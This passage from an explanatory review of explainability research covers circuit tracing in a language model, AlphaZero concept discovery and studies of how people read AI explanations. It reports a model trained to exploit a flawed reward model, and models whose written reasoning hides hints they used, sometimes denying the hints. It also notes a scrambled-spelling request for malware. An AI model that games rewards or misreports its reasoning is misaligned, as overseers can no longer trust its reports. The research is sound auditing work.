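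The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it by changing the activity of Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas concepts, the Texas concepts weakened and Haiku gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the concept of a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas concepts with California concepts, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento".

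This is much better evidence than a pattern in the top examples. The researchers labelled the concepts before they made the changes. If "Texas" had been as misleading a label as "songs" was for neuron 221, the swap would probably have failed. The explanation is also short and uses ideas most people already have.

### How much work tracing takes and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They judged this themselves, so the estimate has the same weakness as other satisfaction ratings. The tests on Haiku gave them a safeguard that most users of explanations don't have, but they ran those tests only on the cases they had picked out as interesting.

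When the method worked, a trained researcher could spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one or two hours, though checking it could take longer. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says this takes a few hours of effort even for prompts of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

Much of this time goes into making the graph small enough to read. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections. Each node is usually one concept at one place in the text, and a program removes the nodes that matter least to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues show what is lost for one prompt that involved completing an acronym. They use a completeness score, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

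| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

These figures show the conflict between faithful and usable explanations. Going from 236 nodes to 27 loses a third of the completeness, and 27 is still far above Cowan's limit of three to five chunks. The researchers therefore group nodes by hand until only a few boxes remain. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed. They say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

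The full graph is incomplete too. In a test on a smaller language model that excluded the easiest prompts, the stand-in predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two agree exactly. This is like explaining Marta's 77 with a table that adds up to 70 and a last row marked "unexplained: +7". The total is right, but nobody knows where the 7 came from. When someone used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for password-stealing software, the model refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

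The method also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws information from. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku answered B. The graph showed that a concept for text following "(B)" promoted this answer, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Max's presentation of his credit model had a similar gap.

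Ameisen and colleagues write that their labels for a model's concepts are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a concept is active. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no concept that was active in all of them. Each "say 'during'" concept was active in only some of the prompts, so that label would describe any one of them too broadly.

### Work since 2025

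Anthropic (2025) released its tracing tools two months after the papers appeared. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, according to a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs. Replication makes it less likely that the circuits are a product of one team's habits, though it doesn't fill the gaps in the graphs.

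A newer approach focuses on the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) compares this part with the small share of human brain activity that people can report and reason with. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to express (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add that the reportable part lies in a band of middle layers.

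The lens avoids one cause of the BERT illusion because its labels come from a concept's average effect on the output rather than from a few striking examples. It could also give researchers much less to read. But most of the processing happens outside the reportable part, so a researcher who read only that part could miss the cause of an answer. The lens also depends on the model having words for a concept, and the model may not have words for everything it learns.

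### Chess concepts without names

The best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a network comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program's internal activity corresponded to many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

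AlphaZero compares possible continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for a direction *v* along which the network's activity *z* was at least as high throughout the continuation it chose as in the ones it rejected:

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

Many directions can meet this condition, so the researchers favoured those that used few neurons. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the right move in positions involving it, could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts at least as well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

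Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
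| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opposing king enough to justify a queen sacrifice a few moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

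Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than the reported figure suggests. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing the solutions. The researchers add that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though players at this level do so anyway.

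If the gain is real, it weakens the argument that people can't use a faithful account of something they have no concept for. The grandmasters seem to have formed new concepts from a few examples, as some people did with the feed rankings. But the grandmasters are among the strongest players in the world and spent a long time on each position. They also learned without any explanation in words. The researchers tried to describe the concepts but say their descriptions may not fully capture them. A grandmaster who has learned such a concept can use it but may be unable to explain it to a beginner.

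### Using AI systems to explain networks

Testing every concept with people would be far too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 30 million concepts in Haiku's stand-in would cost more than $100 million. Zimmermann's group released their participants' answers so that other researchers could build programs to predict which units people will understand. Lindsey and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing and testing explanations.

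Somebody has to check the explanations an AI produces. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from program-generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. Newer models may well write better labels, but a language model that reads the top ten sentences for neuron 221 can make the same mistake as a person, and can repeat it for millions of neurons before anyone notices. A model's description of its own reasoning raises a similar problem, because it may be plausible but unfaithful.

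Researchers can check some explanations without trusting the system that produced them. If an AI system labels a group of concepts in a network as "Texas", a researcher can replace it with the group for California and see whether the network's answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. Checking the label this way is easier than finding it in the first place. The test can expose a wrong label, but it can't show that the explanation has left out another path to the same answer.

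### Settling for partial understanding

Researchers can also look for a partial explanation that serves a particular purpose. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, studied a model that had been deliberately trained to get high marks from a flawed scoring program, which favored recipes containing chocolate even when it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Concepts related to the scoring program's flaws contributed to this answer, though other paths contributed more. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, the answer changed to vegetables. They had explained only a small part of the calculation, but it was enough to find a hidden influence and change the result.

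An auditor who finds the influence of the scoring program has learned something definite about the model, but partial understanding is much less useful for showing that a model has no such faults. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would very likely miss important computations, so an audit that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Tracing gives no satisfying account of three in four prompts, and an auditor who finds nothing may have been looking at one of those.

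## Studies of how people read explanations written by language models

People who want to know why a language model gave an answer can ask it for its reasons, or read the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. Few will trace the model's circuits, which takes a trained researcher hours even for a short prompt. The model's explanation is fluent prose, so they can read it without decoding weights or charts. But the fluency doesn't make it easier to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones or whether the answer is right.

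### Reasoning text and computation

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and it produces each one by running all the text so far, including what it has just written, through its layers. Once a model has written that 16 students remain in a class, it can therefore use that sentence in later steps, and models that reason in writing get more answers right. But the text contains only the output of each run, not the calculation inside the network that produced "16".

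The explanation can therefore leave out something that affected the answer. Suppose Marta's bank replaces its formula with a language model, and a clerk has typed "probably a reject" at the top of her file. The model writes three sentences about her income and debts and rejects her application. To find out whether the note mattered, the bank can delete it and run the model again. If Marta now gets the loan, the note changed the result, even though it wasn't among the stated reasons.

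*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that a model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the researchers added text to a question to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention the added text. Later researchers found the same in models built to reason at length before answering. In some cases, a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but used the hint anyway.

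Researchers disagree about what follows from this. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating reasoning text as a faithful explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Both could be partly right, as the example of the clerk's note suggests. The note might make the model focus on Marta's debts, and the sentences about her debts might then lead to the rejection. The text would correctly show that her debts counted against her, but not why the model focused on them. That may be enough for someone checking the argument, but not for Marta, who would want to challenge the note.

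### Which sentences mattered

Even if the text left nothing out, a reader could still be wrong about which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had solved 15 school maths problems correctly. They deleted one earlier sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

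Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the target, and as a hint they saw how the replacement sentence began. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and the best scorers received a bonus. They got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference.

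One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model started a different sentence when it was deleted. The sentence that repeats the length of a sprint seems the more obvious candidate, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the number is still in the problem.

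Levy and colleagues' test is narrower than the claim they use it to support, that there is a deep gap between how people interpret reasoning text and how models use it. A fact that appears twice can count as having no influence, even if the solution depends on it. A sentence can also count as influential when it changes only the wording or the method. In a problem about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led the model to multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by four. A teacher who checks whether each step of a solution follows from the earlier ones would probably do badly on this test but still judge the solution correctly.

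The test matters for anyone who reads the text to learn what drives the model, as an auditor would. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time. People scored 38% with DeepSeek's texts and 21% with Qwen's. They did worse than guessing on Qwen's texts because their usual way of reading led them to the wrong sentence, not merely because they lacked information.

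### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Most users care more about whether to believe an answer than about how sentences influenced one another. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to use the explanation to estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

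The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. They measured how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Suppose someone rates three right answers at 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones at 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. Random ratings would score 0.5.

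| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations included little of it. People were also too confident about the multiple-choice answers overall, partly because the researchers chose questions whose answers ranged from doubtful to certain. As a result, the models were right only about half the time, and anyone who expected ordinary performance would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

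Another part of the experiment varied how the explanations began ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and whether they were long, short or gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were most confident after long explanations and least confident when given no reasons. But their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, so the longer explanations didn't make them any better at spotting wrong answers.

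People were less confident when the model opened by writing that it wasn't sure. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected these cases afterwards, the result shows what matched wording might achieve but doesn't test it. Matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They gave the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Bansal's participants had the same trouble with the AI's less certain answers.

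People can be more confident in advice without following it more closely. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, then revised their answers after seeing a GPT model's advice. A written justification didn't significantly change how much weight they gave the advice. Whether the advice was correct didn't either, which suggests that they had as much trouble as Steyvers's participants telling good answers from bad.

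### What an answer does without an explanation

Some of this misplaced confidence may come from having any answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some had access to short answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong.

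When accuracy earned no money, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it 9.2%. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The group with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some people must have given a wrong answer in place of one they knew or could have worked out. Capraro told IBM Think, IBM's news site, that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether".

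Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. They still declined to answer far fewer questions than people who had no AI.

The questions were chosen to make the model fail, so the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Several stronger models often answered the same questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues told the model to answer briefly, so they didn't test explanations. But if a bare answer can more than double people's confidence, researchers have to measure the answer's effect separately from the explanation's, as Nicolson's team did with sonographers.

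### Explanations of puzzles and explanations of arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of the explanation by showing the answer first. Twenty-seven students had to find the missing panel in grids of shapes. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. Then they saw an explanation, either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap, and could change their answer again.

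| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer increased people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation made them more confident, with no detectable effect on accuracy, though the experiment had too few participants to rule out a small one.

The researchers then compared several kinds of help in two larger experiments, with 20 students in each group. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test that Bansal's team had also used. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The table shows how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

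| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: agreed when right | Puzzles: corrected when wrong | LSAT: agreed when right | LSAT: corrected when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | – | – | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Nothing more | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On the puzzles, each group had only 80 chances to correct an error. People seem to have corrected 13 errors with written explanations and 30 with probabilities. The differences between the groups narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .055), so the result shows neither that one format works better nor that they work equally well. The groups also saw wrong answers from different systems, Claude and a specialised network called DCNet, and Claude's may have been more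 tempting.

People didn't make the best use of the probabilities. When they read the probabilities themselves, 60.5% of their answers were correct. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 69.5% would have been correct under a simple rule of accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next and otherwise keeping the person's answer. They calculated this from the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

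On the LSAT questions, people did best with written explanations. Those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 55.5% for those who read an expert's explanations. Only the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the AI itself, which got 60%. This group also gave the highest ratings for understanding and clarity, so here people's opinions matched their performance. The finding about accuracy is more reliable than the one about correcting errors. The paper prints the same test statistic for both, probably by mistake in copying, but only the accuracy result is backed by further comparisons between the groups.

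Cohen's team suggest that explanations helped on the LSAT but not on the shape task because people can easily compare an argument in words with a question in words, whereas they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits the idea from the maze experiments that people check advice when checking takes little effort. Probabilities may have helped less on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. But the model, the explanations and the task all changed between the experiments, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference. Even the most successful readers left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

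### Explanations with the evidence beside them

An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, but most questions don't, so a system can supply the missing material alongside its explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this approach in *Show me the evidence* (2026), with 208 online workers who evaluated a language model's fact-checking. The study is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), which treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality of an explanation, besides faithfulness and plausibility.

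Each participant saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group read reasons for the verdict. A second group read why the model was certain or uncertain, for example because two documents contradicted each other. A third group read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage, much like the empty explanations that Eiband's team recommend as a comparison. Everyone could click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

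Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the model was correct or certain. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed thin or faulty. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. More trusting readers might therefore not check the documents when an explanation is wrong but reads smoothly.

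The experiment made checking easier than it usually is. Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away and lightly edited the explanations for quality. In a pilot, participants paid so much attention to the documents that they neglected the AI. The researchers then changed the task, which had been to judge whether a claim was true, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. In an earlier study they cite, people had to follow links to outside sources to see the evidence, and they opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

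Documents can also show whether a verdict is right, but not how the model reached it. A fact-checker may not care about that, but Marta would, because she couldn't learn from any document whether the clerk's note decided her application.

### Asking follow-up questions

Unlike a letter or a chart, a language model can reply to questions. Marta could ask who the "average applicant" is or request a simpler version, as a data scientist's colleagues already can. This would partly overcome the curse of knowledge.

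Follow-up questions help with faithfulness only if the system runs the model again to answer them. Suppose the bank goes back to its original formula and adds a chatbot, and Marta asks whether a debt of 14 would have been low enough. A chatbot that can run the formula will calculate a score of 80 and tell her yes. A chatbot that has only the text of her rejection letter can still write a confident answer, and the two replies may look the same to her. The second reply just gives her more text, which in Steyvers's experiment raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

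She also has to think of the question. Someone with the illusion of explanatory depth feels no need to ask, and a fluent first answer gives her even less reason to. A chatbot could question her instead, for instance by asking her to predict the decision for another applicant and then showing her the actual decision. Similar feedback led Chromik's participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding. To find out whether the conversation taught her anything, researchers would need to test her on further applicants without the chatbot and compare her with someone who read the same amount of text but couldn't ask questions.

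## What reviews and pooled results show

Most papers on explainable AI report no test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory collected 18,254 papers and preprints from Scopus, a large research database. They found that 128 of these, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method on people. The laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* gives the count as 126, and in it Suh recalls that the team had expected the share to be 30% or 40%.

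### What the 0.7% leaves out

The real share is probably much higher than 0.7%, because the team read only 253 of the papers and counted the other 18,001 as having tested nothing on people. A paper entered the collection if its title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". The team read it only if the title or abstract also had "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The words "study" and "participants" were not on the list, so the sentence "We ran a user study with 200 participants" would not have qualified a paper. The search also missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text.

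Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, who found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. At that rate, the collection would contain about 3,650 such papers, nearly 30 times the number Suh's team counted. The collection also includes papers that used explanation methods to make scientific discoveries, which may not need a test with ordinary users. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, though even a rate of one in five would leave most methods untested with users.

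Of the 237 relevant papers the team read, 54% included a test with people. Thirteen of these didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether participants found the method explainable. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas describes a survey of three leading machine learning conferences, which found that most accepted papers on explainability proposed new methods and very few dealt with applications or evaluation.

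### How much explanations add

Researchers have still run enough experiments to combine in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The newest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In 2024, the same researchers published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 74 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covers only nine articles, but it directly compares AI advice with and without explanations.

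All three report a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. If loan officers working alone decide an average of 70 out of 100 applications correctly, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.5 would mean an average of five more correct decisions per 100 applications.

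| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect size | Correct decisions per 100 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI or people alone | 0.53 | 5.3 more |
| | People with AI or the better of the two alone | −0.35 | 3.5 fewer |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI or people alone | 0.64 | 6.4 more |
| | People with AI or the better of the two alone | −0.23 | 2.3 fewer |
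| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | People with AI and explanations or people alone | 0.59 | 5.9 more |
| | People with AI and explanations or people with AI only | 0.07 | 0.7 more |

People can do better with an AI's help than alone and still do worse than the AI would by itself. Suppose a bank's officers judge 70 applications correctly on their own and 75 with a model's help, while the model alone would judge 79 correctly. The model improves the officers' decisions, but the bank would get four more right by using the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest gains over people working alone when the AI was better at the task than the people were.

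The 2026 analysis also found that AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is the most encouraging pooled result for explanations, but it comes from comparing different experiments. Those with explanations may also have had stronger AI or easier tasks. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for making multiple comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and the disagreements were over papers whose full text it couldn't open.

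The 2024 analysis found no sign that explanations helped people working with AI outperform whichever of the two did better alone. This is consistent with the newer result, because an explanation could help people do better than they would on their own without bringing them up to the AI's performance.

Schemmer's last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of explanations, which added less than one correct decision per 100 on average. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 fewer to 3 more, so the data don't rule out a modest benefit. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a much wider range for the true effect in a new study, from −0.59 to 0.74, or from about six fewer correct decisions per 100 to seven more. They also counted displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, although a confidence score gives no reasons.

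*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the comparison with 27 articles. In the part that compared explained advice with advice alone, which had 7,706 participants, explanations again added little. Even that small average gain may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias, for example from selective reporting, tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, though the studies may have been too varied to reveal one. On this evidence, a bank couldn't expect its officers to decide better if it replaced its SHAP tables with counterfactuals.

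These averages measure overall performance, so they can hide a decline in how well people catch the model's mistakes. The loan officer who made better decisions overall but caught fewer of those mistakes would count as a success in every average.

### Why the studies disagree

Results differ partly because researchers give people different tasks. Some ask people to predict the model's output (a proxy task), while others ask them to get the answer right themselves (a decision task). Schemmer and colleagues cite one study in which some explanations helped people predict a model's output and another in which feature-based explanations did not help them classify texts. Buçinca's 2020 experiment with photographs of meals found a similar mismatch even though it used the same explanations for both tasks.

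A decision task in an experiment can also differ greatly from a real job. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real-world uses they were developed for. But the type of task can't fully explain the disagreement, because both the largest benefit and the largest harm in Schemmer's direct comparison came from decision tasks, one about type 1 diabetes and the other about predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

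The explanations may also contain useful information that people fail to extract. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and Bansal's experiment on reviews. It estimates that explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% respectively over the AI's prediction alone, if they had helped people make full use of the information in the texts. People got better at spotting deception with all three kinds of explanation tested, so explanations can help even though the average effect is near zero.

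People may need practice to get this benefit, and most experiments give them very little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

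When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better than either alone, with an effect size of +0.30. In the loan example, these effects amount to three fewer correct decisions and three more, respectively. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

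Feedback could have this effect because it lets people learn which explanations often accompany wrong answers. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation when its answer was wrong, would need feedback to discover the pattern. But the positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the better results in the studies with feedback may have other causes. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

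Even if such experiments succeed, many workplaces can't provide the feedback. A bank finds out years later whether a borrower repays, and if it rejects Marta, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. A loan officer could more easily practise on old loans whose outcomes the bank knows, but those include only people it lent to.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Results from crowd workers may understate what professionals would gain, but the two groups often did different tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so there is also little evidence about how professionals rely on AI advice. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI, whose mistakes the researchers had chosen.

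### Whether explanations produce trust

Results also differ between studies because some measure trust and others measure what people do. In their review, Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, because someone can trust a very accurate system, accept everything it suggests and perform well without telling right advice from wrong. They also found that researchers use several competing definitions of appropriate reliance, so even studies of behaviour can be hard to compare.

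The distinction matters for a recent argument that the whole field should change course. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by almost 50 researchers on the explanations that developers add to complex models for users. They take the main aim of such explanations to be trust, following a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began in 2016. They argue that the field can't achieve this aim because a faithful explanation of a complex model overwhelms users and a simple one misrepresents the model.

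This is close to the argument that any usable account of a complex model must leave something out, and the same objections apply. Some complex models have short, accurate descriptions, and a partial explanation can be enough. The position paper's claim about trust is easier to test because it concerns how explanations affect people.

Afroogh and colleagues write that the evidence contradicts the idea that explanations effectively build trust and keep it at the right level. The best pooled figure on building trust comes from Atf and Lewis (2025), who combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the relationship is roughly linear, explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust.

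Trust tends to be slightly higher when a system is more explainable. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their summary but "weak" in their analysis, and "weak" is correct on the scale they use. The correlation doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, and people who like a system may rate it highly for both explainability and trust.

A correlation between explanations and trust can't show whether people trust a model as much as they should. If an explanation reveals that a model is unreliable, people should trust the model less, but a study that treats more trust as success would count this against the explanation. Afroogh's team acknowledge this when they discuss explanations that reduce trust. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI gave them advice with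 explanations. This is a serious failure to catch bad advice, but the drop includes the effect of the advice itself, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse.

Evidence about behaviour is more relevant, but mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which measures meant to improve appropriate reliance worked, five in which they backfired and six with no clear effect. The measures included explanations and other changes to how people received advice. These results support the position paper's warning that explanations don't reliably produce well-judged trust, but they don't show that explanations can't produce it.

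The paper's main alternative is for experts to test AI systems and certify that they work. It compares this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have relied on safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. The paper also proposes more rigorous scientific foundations, systems designed for particular groups of users, and continued study of models' internals by specialists.

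Certification would help users who mainly need to know whether a system is reliable, without requiring them to understand a neural network. But a certified model still makes mistakes, and a loan officer can't use a certificate to identify which of today's recommendations are wrong. Marta also couldn't learn from it why the bank refused her or what she could challenge, which European law entitles her to know if the decision was fully automated.
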